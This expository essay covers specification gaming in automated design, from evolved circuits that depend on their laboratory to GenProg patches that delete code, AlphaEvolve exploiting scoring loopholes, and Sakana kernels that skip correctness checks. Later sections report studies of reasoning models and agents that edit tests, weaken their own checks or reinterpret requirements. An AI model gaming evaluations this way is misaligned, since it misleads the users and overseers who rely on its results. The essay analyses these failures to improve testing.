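In a device demonstrated in 1958, Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, each one changed where the current went next. The trainer rewarded useful behaviour by allowing more current, which let the threads grow, but did not specify their form. The threads' growth was also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic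 fields and the chemistry of the solution. After about half a day of training, one dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Pask grew others that responded to magnetism and to acidity.

Here a person did the training, with no population of candidates, but the selection worked in a similar way. Research on computing with unusual materials has continued. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues mention renewed interest in evolving other physical substrates as one reason to return to analogue circuits.

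Bird and Layzell argue that no practical simulation could produce such a sensor, because its programmer has to decide in advance which stimuli exist and how each one affects the device. Unplanned interactions in simulators, like the collisions between body parts that threw Sims's creatures into the air, come from errors in the program. A sensor that relied on one would detect nothing in a real room, so the argument holds for engineering purposes. It also means that a simulator protects a design from the accidents of a particular laboratory, since a simulated circuit cannot pick up a radio signal that the program leaves out.

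### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

An earlier circuit on the same board depended on the instrument the experimenter was using to observe it. Layzell wanted a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. The search could use two transistors and a 2.8-volt supply. It scored each circuit on the difference between its outputs for 50 low and 50 high inputs, presented in random order, and the maximum score was 140,000.

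After about 2,000 generations without a usable gate, the search found one and raised its score to around 133,000 within a few dozen more. The circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line, and its current was instead returning to the supply through the oscilloscope, whose input acts as a resistance of 10 million ohms. The gate stopped working when Layzell unplugged the instrument. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit later worked in simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The dependency was fairly harmless once known, because an ordinary resistor could presumably become part of the design.

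Replacing the transistors hardly changed the NOT gate's score. But in the oscillators, swapping in nominally identical transistors shifted the frequency by as much as 30 percent, thirty times the error allowed in a successful run. A test that changed only the components would therefore have passed the NOT gate, and a test that changed only the instruments might have passed the oscillators.

Bird and Layzell could not establish what set the oscillators' timing. They ruled out a beat between two faster oscillations as the source. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the board did not oscillate. They thought the switches almost certainly played an important part, but they could probe only the outside of the switch chips.

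Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, so the disturbance that reached the circuits must have been tiny. A stopped circuit worked again after the computer reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off. It oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order, perhaps because that sequence left an electric charge somewhere in the circuit. The disturbance from the iron may have removed that charge, and reloading may have restored it.

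The search loaded every candidate in the same way, so the scores could not have revealed this. If an engineer had copied the finished wiring exactly onto a new board, the new circuit would not have oscillated.

### Evolving across an operating envelope

Conventional designers also have to deal with variation between parts of the same type. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor. Its current gain is typically 350, but can be anywhere from 200 to 800 in an individual transistor.

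Suppose an amplifier feeds a BC109 transistor a fixed 10 microamps, runs from a 9-volt supply, and passes the amplified current through a 1,300-ohm resistor. With a gain of 350, the current is 3.5 milliamps and the resistor drops 4.55 volts, which puts the output near the middle of the supply, where it can swing both ways. A gain of 800 would require 8 milliamps and 10.4 volts across the resistor. The supply can't provide that, so the output sticks near zero. Engineers avoid this with a design that needs only some minimum gain, but according to Layzell it takes about four times as many external components. A search that tests every candidate with the same transistor doesn't measure how they perform at other gains, so it doesn't favor designs with the extra components.

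Temperature is harder to vary than parts. To select for circuits that work across a wide temperature range, the experimenter would have to heat and cool each candidate during its trial. Even a one-second trial is too short for that, and chip packages cannot withstand such rapid changes. Layzell therefore preferred Thompson's plan to test each candidate on several chips, each kept at a different temperature.

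Thompson carried out the plan and described it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). The operating envelope had seven parameters: temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing variation, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and position on the chip. Thompson continued evolving the final population from the tone experiment on five FPGAs kept at the limits of the envelope. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, but there was no guarantee that a circuit would also work at untested combinations inside the envelope. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) addressed the same problem.

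Running five chips side by side requires more hardware but doesn't lengthen the trials. On a single chip, the same five tests would have extended each trial from five seconds to 25, and the original run from two weeks to ten. If each of the seven parameters had just two extremes, covering the whole envelope would mean testing 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Testing them in turn would take 640 seconds per candidate, or about five years for the 250,000 trials of the original run. Five chips can represent five of the 128 combinations at once, and whether a sample of that size is enough is a general question about testing.

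Another way to get some robustness is to keep more than one design. Layzell evolved a NOT gate with ten transistors available. The best circuit used eight and failed if any one of them was missing. But when Layzell removed a transistor and tested the whole population of 50, at least one of the other circuits always scored above 75 percent of the maximum. The same was true in almost every case with two removed. Thompson's population had behaved similarly when moved to a new part of the chip. Layzell suggested that evolved circuits might be portable if a factory made a population instead of a single design, though someone would then have to test the candidates on every unit and choose one.

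Garvie and colleagues worked on a smaller version of the copying problem. They evolved circuits on an array of 256 configurable transistors to control a wheeled robot that used a deliberately poor camera. In some runs they required the circuit to work in several areas of the array. This is a useful test of whether a circuit depends on its position, but all the areas were on the same chip.

### A new circuit for each temperature

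Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed evolving a new circuit whenever a change in temperature made the old one fail, rather than evolving one circuit for the whole temperature range. NASA Tech Briefs describes a simulated logic gate that had evolved at 27 °C and responded wrongly by 180 °C. A second search at 180 °C produced a gate that came close to the desired behaviour. In the same article, the engineers also proposed covering a wide range with a set of circuits, each evolved for a small part of it.

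Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, tested whether evolution could restore overheated circuits on a real chip. They evolved three circuits at room temperature, aimed a jet of hot air at the chip until each one malfunctioned, and restarted the evolutionary search while the chip was hot. A rectifier, which passes only half of each wave, recovered at 280 °C, although its error score was about 6,000, up from 4,500 at room temperature. An amplifier recovered at 245 °C.

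The measurements are more informative for the third circuit, a filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and suppress a 10 kHz one.

| Filter | Gain at 1 kHz (dB) | Change in gain from 1 to 10 kHz (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and measured at 27 °C | 3 | −14 |
| The same circuit at 230 °C | −12 | −4 |
| Evolved again at 230 °C | 1 | −7 |

The first filter made the low tone 1.4 times larger and passed the high tone only a fifth as well as the low one. In the heat, it cut the low tone to a quarter of its original size and passed the two tones almost equally well. The new search, which could only use what the components could still do at that temperature, restored almost all of the amplification, but the filter still passed the high tone nearly half as well as the low one.

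Above 280 °C the evolutionary algorithm could not recover the circuit, because the chip's switches behaved like fixed resistors regardless of the control voltage. The processor that ran the algorithm stayed at room temperature. On a spacecraft it would have to be protected from the same conditions or survive them. Later experiments repeated the recovery at −196.6 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and included preliminary tests of the processor in the cold. Keymeulen and colleagues add that the limits in practice will be failure rates and lifetimes, which short laboratory runs do not measure.

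Only the search procedure carried over from one temperature to another. It needs a test signal, a known correct answer and a pause in the circuit's normal work. A search could take as little as 20 seconds, and an instrument on a planetary probe might well be able to pause for that long. Layzell had objected to this kind of adaptation in 1998 because a circuit in continuous use could not stop for it. Keymeulen and colleagues also suggest finding good configurations before launch and storing them, so that the spacecraft only has to switch between them.

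### What designers take for granted in a logic gate

The same JPL group also wanted to evolve circuits that could be manufactured, and most of the difficulties in that work were unrelated to heat. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, describes logic gates that evolved in simulation and passed their tests but were unusable because they failed requirements an engineer would not think to write down.

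One OR gate gave the right output for all four combinations of its two inputs. But the search had tested them in only one order, and when the group later tried every relevant transition, the output fell very slowly. An AND gate worked with a fixed load but could not properly drive a copy of itself, so it would be useless in a larger circuit. A NAND gate gave correct answers when its inputs changed within microseconds but wrong ones when they changed over seconds, apparently because it relied on stored charge that leaked away when the inputs changed slowly.

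The obvious remedy is to add the missing tests. For a two-input gate, covering the transitions takes seven input steps instead of four, and testing at slow speeds requires a much longer simulation. For the loading problem, Stoica and colleagues found a faster remedy, which was to let the search connect inputs only to the gate terminals of transistors, which draw almost no current. This made it much easier for one circuit to drive another and cut the time needed to evolve such circuits by nearly a factor of ten. A design rule like this excludes whole classes of bad candidates before any trial, whereas an extra test has to reject them one at a time.

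With these precautions, the search found a new six-transistor circuit that acts as a NAND gate or a NOR gate depending on its supply voltage. The group had it manufactured, and measurements on the silicon agreed well with the simulation. They describe it as the first evolved circuit layout made as its own chip. Although the search had used only the nominal voltage and temperature, the design also passed later checks with the supply 10 percent too high or too low, and at −20 and 200 °C. Most, but not all, of the group's other evolved gates also passed. At least for small gates in a conventional technology, a search under nominal conditions sometimes produces robust designs, but each design still has to be checked.

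### Replications on modern chips

For almost two decades nobody could easily repeat Thompson's kind of experiment, because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series and manufacturers no longer published what each configuration bit in their chips did. In 2015, enthusiasts showed that they had worked out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) measured how much nominally identical chips differ. They designed an oscillator by hand, connecting 96 logic blocks in sequence, and loaded it onto four FPGAs in the same room. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent. No search had adapted the circuit to any chip, so the spread comes from differences in the silicon.

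Whether 6 percent matters depends on the design. An oscillator with a 10 percent tolerance would pass on all four. But Layzell describes a simulated circuit of Thompson's that produced 4 kHz as the beat between two much faster oscillations. If those ran at 10.000 and 10.004 MHz, speeding up the second by 0.1 percent would change the beat to about 14 kHz. Evolved circuits can contain such sensitive balances without anyone knowing, because the search adjusts them on the chip where they happen to work.

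Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator on one chip. The program counted pulses for one second, and the score was the inverse of the difference between the count and the target. The winner reached the maximum score, but its output was a steady high voltage with irregularly spaced dips, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including a trial that was too short. The score also had no term for regularity, so a thousand evenly spaced pulses would receive the same score as a thousand in clumps. The ratio in Layzell's formula would have prevented this.

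On two other iCE40 chips, the evolved circuit gave no measurable output. On a third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to zero. It recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration to 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start, by which time the chip had nearly warmed to its usual temperature. One circuit on four chips is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate, but this circuit failed more completely than the tone circuit, which kept working imperfectly when Thompson changed its temperature or position.

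A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a successful repeat of the tone experiment on the iCE40. This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on a peculiarity of one discontinued chip. The set-up could also reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier set-ups. If the baseline is the 3.5 seconds that Whitley and colleagues needed to load a circuit, loading now takes about 27 milliseconds. Each tone trial still requires five seconds of listening, so the total falls only from 8.5 seconds to about 5. The time saved would be enough for a short extra test of each candidate, but not for a full second trial on another chip.

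### The price of robustness

Adding a chip, a temperature or a longer measurement to the trials lowers the scores of candidates that depend on the old conditions. It also uses time or equipment that could have gone into trying more designs. A less obvious drawback is that the dependency may have been the reason for evolving the circuit on real hardware. A search that scores candidates on five chips will not keep a timing effect that exists on only one, however useful it was. Layzell thought that testing on several chips at different temperatures was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits without imposing design rules, but wondered whether it was too limiting at such an early stage. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand but risk losing what unconventional designs can offer, such as new sensors.

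A circuit's dependence on a particular chip can be acceptable if its settings never have to work on another one. Whitley and colleagues point to work by Takahashi and others on chips whose clock signals arrive at slightly the wrong times because of manufacturing variations. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the timing of each chip after it leaves the production line, so every chip gets its own settings. The manufacturer has to run a search and a test for each chip, and presumably again if the chip ages.

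If a design has to be copied, claims that an evolved circuit uses remarkably few parts should be treated with some care. The two-resistor amplifier uses fewer parts than the one engineers actually build, but it depends on its particular transistor. An evolved circuit may also use fewer parts partly because it lacks the ones that would make it work under other conditions. A fair comparison would evolve the circuit across the same range of parts and temperatures that the conventional design has to meet before counting the components.

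## Software and algorithms, where winners can be checked on held-out tests

Retesting a program takes much less time and equipment than retesting a circuit. Whitley and colleagues needed three more chips, a heat source and a refrigerator to learn how one evolved oscillator behaved outside the conditions of its search. A programmer can run the winner of a software search on a thousand new inputs in seconds, and every copy of the program is identical. Researchers can therefore check all the winners, including those that look normal, and report what share of them fail. They cannot calculate that share from a collection of anecdotes such as that of Dharna and colleagues.

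A program can pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem, so it needs to be tested on new inputs. Suppose a program must return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are the pairs (2, 5), (1, 9) and (3, 4). A program that always returns the second number passes all three. It is wrong on half of random pairs, so it would pass a held-out test of ten such pairs only about once in a thousand tries.

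### Program repair

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced GenProg in 2009 to repair faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies the source code, some tests the program passes, and at least one it fails because of the bug. GenProg records which statements run during the failing test and makes most of its changes there. It can delete a statement or insert one from elsewhere in the same program, but it never writes a new one. They restricted it this way because a programmer who forgot a safety check in one function has probably written it correctly in another.

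GenProg scores each candidate by the tests it passes, counting the originally failing test ten times as much as each of the others. With five passing tests and one failing test, the faulty program scores 5. A candidate that fixes the bug but breaks two working features scores 13, so GenProg keeps it as a starting point for further changes. The search ends when a candidate scores 15 by passing all six tests. GenProg then removes any unnecessary changes and returns the rest as a patch.

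Lehman and colleagues describe two cases in which programs passed weak tests without doing the task. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files on disk. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing, so perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population.

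The empty list is a case of objective misspecification, and requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input fixes it. Deleting the files was an evaluator exploit, and to prevent it the engineer has to store the targets where candidate programs cannot write. The second failure is also harder to trace, because one program's action changed the scores of all the others.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 bugs in large open-source programs. They reported patches for 55 of them, at a computing cost of about $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches and those of two related systems. They reran the tests properly, then studied each patch to judge whether it really fixed the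 bug. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality.

| System | Bugs with a reported patch | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 27 | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no reported patch passed the tests. These patches were accepted because the scripts that ran the tests were defective, and some checked only that the program had ended without an error code. For another 16 bugs, the patches passed but were still wrong because the tests covered too little. Most of these patches amounted to deleting a piece of the program, which passes whenever no test depends on that piece. Some of the deletions opened security holes. Kali's results suggest that GenProg's elaborate search did little more than find code to delete.

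GenProg correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs, or 2 percent. That is 4 percent of the 55 bugs it was said to have repaired, and 11 percent of the 18 for which it produced a patch that passed every test. The last rate is the most useful to an engineer with such a patch, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 percent.

Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, responded with Smith, Barr and colleagues in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). The paper treated wrong patches as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but does poorly on new data. The researchers used small programs written by students, with two independent sets of tests for each exercise, one to guide the search for patches and the other to judge the results. Patches that passed the first set often failed part of the second, and some broke features that had worked before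 the repair. Searches that used more thorough tests produced better patches.

Martinez and colleagues later tried three repair systems on 224 bugs in Java programs. The systems produced patches that passed the tests for 47 bugs, and the researchers judged that nine of these, or 19 percent, had a correct patch. This result falls within the wide range from the first study, which is some confirmation because the language, bugs and judges were all different. For repair systems of that generation, passing the tests was weak evidence of a correct repair. Both figures provide little evidence about current language models, which can write new code and draw on a great deal of code written by other people.

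### Loopholes in mathematical scoring code

Many problems in mathematics involve finding an object with a good numerical property, such as a dense packing of spheres. Anyone can check such an object without knowing how it was found. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly of this kind, and reported both the successes and the failures.

In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve starts each new search program from the best object found so far, so the final result often comes from a series of specialized programs, with early ones making large improvements and later ones making fine adjustments. In a second mode, the program must produce a construction for any size n, and its score is the average over many sizes.

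The first problem was to find a function for which a certain integral was large, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the scoring code's numerical integration and scored impossibly well. For example, if an integration routine samples a function every 0.01 and treats it as constant in between, a spike 0.0001 wide that sits on a sample point counts for a hundred times its true area. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, which a program can integrate without this error.

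Another loophole arose in the problem of finding how few triangles a network of points and lines can contain, given the share of possible lines that are present. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a graph of triangle density against line density. The scoring code joined the plotted points with straight segments and rewarded a smaller area underneath.

The true curve of minimum values consists of arches, and a straight segment between two points on an arch passes below it. At a line density of 1/2 the minimum triangle density is 0, and at 2/3 it is 0.222. Halfway between these line densities, the segment gives 0.111 but the true minimum is 0.119, so the code scored networks that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the arches as possible.

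The repair used a known inequality, by which raising the line density by some amount raises the minimum triangle density by at most three times that amount. Each network therefore gives a valid upper limit on the minimum at higher line densities, along a line of slope 3, and at lower ones, along a horizontal line. In the example, the limit halfway between the two networks is 0.222. Limits found this way can be higher than the true minimum but never lower, and using networks with closer line densities makes them more accurate. With the new score, the search converged on the correct curve.

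The researchers noticed this error because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. If no minimum had been proven, the same result would have looked like a record.

### Distances that were almost equal

Paul Erdős asked whether there is a convex polygon whose every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the researchers on the AlphaEvolve project, describes the first attempt at checking candidate polygons in a blog post reproduced as *math discovery at scale*. The code treated distances as equal if they agreed to within a small numerical tolerance. AlphaEvolve exploited the tolerance by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

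A polygon with eight corners is enough to defeat such a check. Four corners sit in a short column, 0.0001 apart, and the other four in a similar column one unit away. Both columns bulge outwards very slightly to keep the polygon convex. The distances from each corner to the four opposite ones then agree to about 0.00000005. If the tolerance is a millionth, the code wrongly accepts the polygon as a solution to Erdős's problem.

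The version in the paper takes the four distances closest in value, calculates how far they depart from their average, and divides this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Dividing by the square cancels the gain from crowding corners together, because when the corners in each column move ten times closer, the differences in distance shrink by a factor of a hundred. Dividing by the side length alone would still reward crowding. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every corner had four.

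Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic for checks of this kind. Exact arithmetic stores one third as the fraction 1/3, so a program can test whether two distances are equal without rounding error. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through every step, which helps when a condition must hold everywhere, as in the positivity checks mentioned earlier. For example, the function (x − 0.25)² − 0.0001 is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, but negative near 0.25. For x anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, the square lies between 0 and 0.0025, so the function lies between −0.0001 and 0.0024. Because the lower limit is negative, positivity has not been established, and the check rejects the function.

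These methods have drawbacks. An interval check can reject a sound candidate until the programmer divides the range into smaller pieces. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast check using floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one using fractions. For another, about points lying on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which made the check exact but excluded some arrangements that might have been better.

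A tolerance is acceptable if a theorem justifies it. In the kissing problem, the aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlaps. The score is the total overlap, which in practice doesn't reach exactly zero because of rounding. If the total is below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. To check this arrangement, a program has to measure the 175,528 distances between pairs of spheres and apply that argument.

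Using a language model in the evaluator creates a loophole that cannot be closed by checking the arithmetic. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, each played by a cheap language model with its own rules about lying. A logically perfect strategy should have earned $110 every time but averaged $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. Clearer wording helped a little, but the programs that earned the full $110 told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully.

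### How many improvements were real

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. Most of the improvements were small. One upper limit fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and the side of the smallest known cube that holds 11 unit cubes fell from 2.912 to 2.895. Others were more substantial. For example, the largest known set of points on a 64 by 64 grid that contains no isosceles triangle grew from 110 to 112, a size that other researchers had guessed was possible but failed to reach in months of trying.

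Georgiev and colleagues' count of problems tried and their reported outcomes are both unusually trustworthy. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, and they published many of the constructions so that others could check them. But people picked the problems partly because they suited the method, and some of the successes needed expert help. AlphaEvolve could not improve the record for one problem about differences between whole numbers until the researchers gave it the code for a known construction. Tao told Quanta that AI models in general are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Google DeepMind (2026) lists later records from AlphaEvolve, among them better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that any sufficiently large network must contain.

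Researchers used AlphaEvolve to confirm what they thought was the exact range of two coefficients for which an inequality about polynomials holds. The results showed that the range was slightly larger. The researchers had overlooked the effect of the requirement that the polynomial's zeros add up to zero.

A construction meant to work for every size needs to be tested on sizes that were not used to score it. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was asked for a method that works on a square grid of any size, but it was scored only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36 or 2,025. It found programs that were optimal for all of those. When the researchers ran one of these programs on the sizes in between, it sometimes gave the best tiling and sometimes did not. This held-out test took almost no effort and showed which sizes the program could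 be relied on for.

Held-out tests are not always feasible. In a problem about sets of numbers whose sums and products both take few values, AlphaEvolve produced sets of about 30,000 numbers that were slightly better than the expected limit for large sets. After analysing the method, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sets' limited size and would disappear in much larger ones. It depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of elements, which is 2.3 for 30,000 and only 5.4 for 1 followed by a hundred zeros. No computer could test a set large enough to show this, so the researchers had to understand the construction.

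### Faster code for graphics processors

A kernel is a small program that a graphics processor (GPU) runs on many pieces of data at once. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so companies have applied automated design to them. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system in which language models write the kernels. Sakana reported that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions.

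Users who tried some of the kernels could not reproduce the gains. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It had also found other loopholes in the tasks. The company tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper. Outsiders found the problem within days because the kernels were public and took only minutes to rerun.

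Scoring programs on speed strongly rewards any that exploit a gap in the correctness check, because the fastest program is one that does nothing. Suppose the score is the speedup over a standard kernel that takes 1 millisecond. A rewrite that takes 0.5 milliseconds scores 2. A kernel that returns immediately might take 0.01 milliseconds and score 100, so if the check misses it once, it displaces every correct candidate.

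Engineers can independently check such claims against hardware limits. If a task requires reading 2 gigabytes of data and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, no correct kernel can finish in less than 1 millisecond. An engineer can therefore reject a reported time of 0.01 milliseconds without running the kernel.

Some benchmark tasks are themselves faulty. KernelBench (Ouyang et al., 2025) is a widely used set of 250 tasks. One multiplies matrices, keeps the largest number in each row, and subtracts the average of what is left. Only one number is left in each row, so it equals its own average and the answer is always zero. The task was presumably meant to measure fast multiplication, but a kernel that skips the multiplication and returns zeros is correct for every possible input, so no held-out test would reject it.

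In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a paper from Sakana AI itself, Lange and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks of this kind had exploitable loopholes and tested kernels under too narrow a range of conditions. They built a replacement that varies those conditions, which is essentially the remedy Thompson chose for his circuits.

### Rates in language models

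Dharna and colleagues argue from their cases that large language models can make the old failures worse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often models score well by doing something their users would not want. They built eight settings where this is possible, three of which involve coding.

The coding problems show how such a setting makes unintended solutions easy to count. Each problem comes with several tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. The model sees the results of its attempts, has three tries, and may decline to submit. A correct program fails the faulty test, so any submission that passes every test must have been adjusted to satisfy that one. In another setting, a model has to complete a list of tasks, one of which has no description. The model fails if it invents an answer in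 the right format without mentioning that the description is missing.

All the leading models tested did such things at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The comparison between training stages should stay relevant longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning, largely on mathematics and coding problems with answers a program can check. The second model gamed its specification more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The average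 increase was 301 percent in the coding settings, to about four times the original rate, and 43 percent in the others.

The smallest increase came from a pair in which the first model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning and the second had received another kind of training besides reinforcement learning. Without that pair, the smallest increase was 56 percent. The two models in each pair share a common origin, so the comparison is fairly close to a controlled experiment.

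Greater ability could explain part of the rise. The researchers note that the earlier models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance of gaming them. Suppose a model gets far enough to game a setting in 40 percent of its runs and does so in half of those, for an overall rate of 20 percent. If training raises the 40 percent to 80 percent and the model still games the setting in half of those runs, the overall rate doubles, even though the model is no more likely to game the setting when it can. The overall rate still matters to anyone who has to use the output, but a developer who wants to lower it would need to know separately how often the model can game the setting and how often it then does.

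The scores in two of the settings are also biased. In one, a model handles customers and should invite each of them to rate it. Its score is how much more often it omits the invitation for hostile customers than for friendly ones, with negative differences counted as zero. A model that treats both groups alike will therefore score above zero on average, because negative differences no longer cancel the positive ones that arise by chance. If such a model omitted half of all invitations and each rate came from 50 conversations, a number chosen for illustration, its average score would be about 4 percentage points. This bias is too small to explain the main result, but it makes very low scores hard to interpret.

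Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed their specifications more often with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where it gamed the specification less often with the high budget. Allowing a model to give up, or telling it not to use a particular loophole, lowered the rates substantially but not to zero.

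### Agents that check their own designs

In most of these experiments, a person wrote the scoring code, but an AI agent that designs a system may also write the calculations meant to show that it will work. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, studied this in planning large software systems, where a design must stay within limits on memory, delay and cost. In each trial, one language model played both an architect, who proposed a design, and an auditor, who criticised it. The architect wrote short programs to estimate whether the design met the limits.

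When a design failed, agents changed many of these estimates. Wang and Liu sort the behaviour into three types. In physical-layer gaming, the agent alters the assumed properties of the hardware. GPT-4o, for example, brought a delay of 550 milliseconds under its limit of 500 by assuming, without a source, that the hardware was faster. In validation-layer gaming, the agent weakens the test, for instance by removing a check or trying only the easiest case. In semantic-layer gaming, it changes what the customer asked for.

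In the clearest case of the third type, a system had to handle 100,000 orders per second with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the design needed more than 71. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as architect, correctly said the task was impossible. Acting as auditor, it disagreed and suggested shrinking each order to 23 bytes and keeping only three minutes of data. That comes to 18 million orders and about 0.4 gigabytes. The arithmetic is right and the data would fit, but hardly any business could use such a system.

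Wang and Liu then took the calculations away from the agent. It had to submit a structured description of its design, and a separate program calculated the memory, delay and cost with formulas that the agent could neither see nor edit. This ended the first two types of gaming, although the formulas could still contain errors, as any simulator can. The third type continued, with the agent reinterpreting the requirements in 7 of 45 trials (16 percent). The trials used only three design problems, so this figure is weak evidence about other problems. Some of the models also differed from those in the first experiment, so an exact before-and-after comparison is not possible.

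### From code to hardware

Wang and Liu's experiments concern computing resources in systems that nobody built. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) reports a result closer to mechanical engineering. A general-purpose language model redesigned a stent, the mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, by changing about 1,650 values in a computer model of its shape. It lowered the objective by a third, using 15 simulations and $19 of language-model calls.

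The gain persisted in a held-out test, an independent and more detailed simulation of the stent's whole deployment. In another check, the researchers shuffled the simulation results among the crowns, the bends in the mesh. The model then stopped targeting the crowns that were actually under the most strain, so it had been using the results and not just general knowledge about stents. Neither check would have detected an error shared by both simulations, such as a wrong assumption about the artery.

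The software record is a better guide to how hardware designs fail than to how often they fail. A patch that deletes an untested feature is like the bracket that lost its sideways stiffness, because in each case the score left out something the owner needs. But GenProg's figure of 2 in 18 depends on the tests programmers had written for particular programs, and nothing comparable determines the rate for antennas or valves. The software counts also leave out failures caused by differences between physical copies of a design.

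In other respects, physical designs are easier to check than software. A bracket that carries 200 newtons will almost certainly carry 199, whereas a program can work for every input except one. A physical test therefore usually covers a range of similar conditions, although evolved circuits like Thompson's, with their finely balanced delays, show that engineers can't assume this. A bracket also can't interfere with its own test. An agent that draws the bracket, sets up the simulation and reports the result might be able to, for example by deleting the file that contains the target load, so the rates measured in software agents are most relevant to hardware when engineers give an agent all three tasks. AlphaEvolve's contribution to a circuit in one of Google's chips, for instance, was still code when engineers checked it.

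## Designs that were built, measured and put to use

A few designs from automated searches have gone into spacecraft, commercial chips and physics laboratories, where people who had not run the searches came to rely on them. The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites is the best documented. Its designers published their scoring formulas and measurements, and described what happened when the mission's requirements changed.

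### An antenna for three small satellites

The Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg with fuel. Each had two antennas, one on top and one on the bottom. According to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003), an antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 g, and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide.

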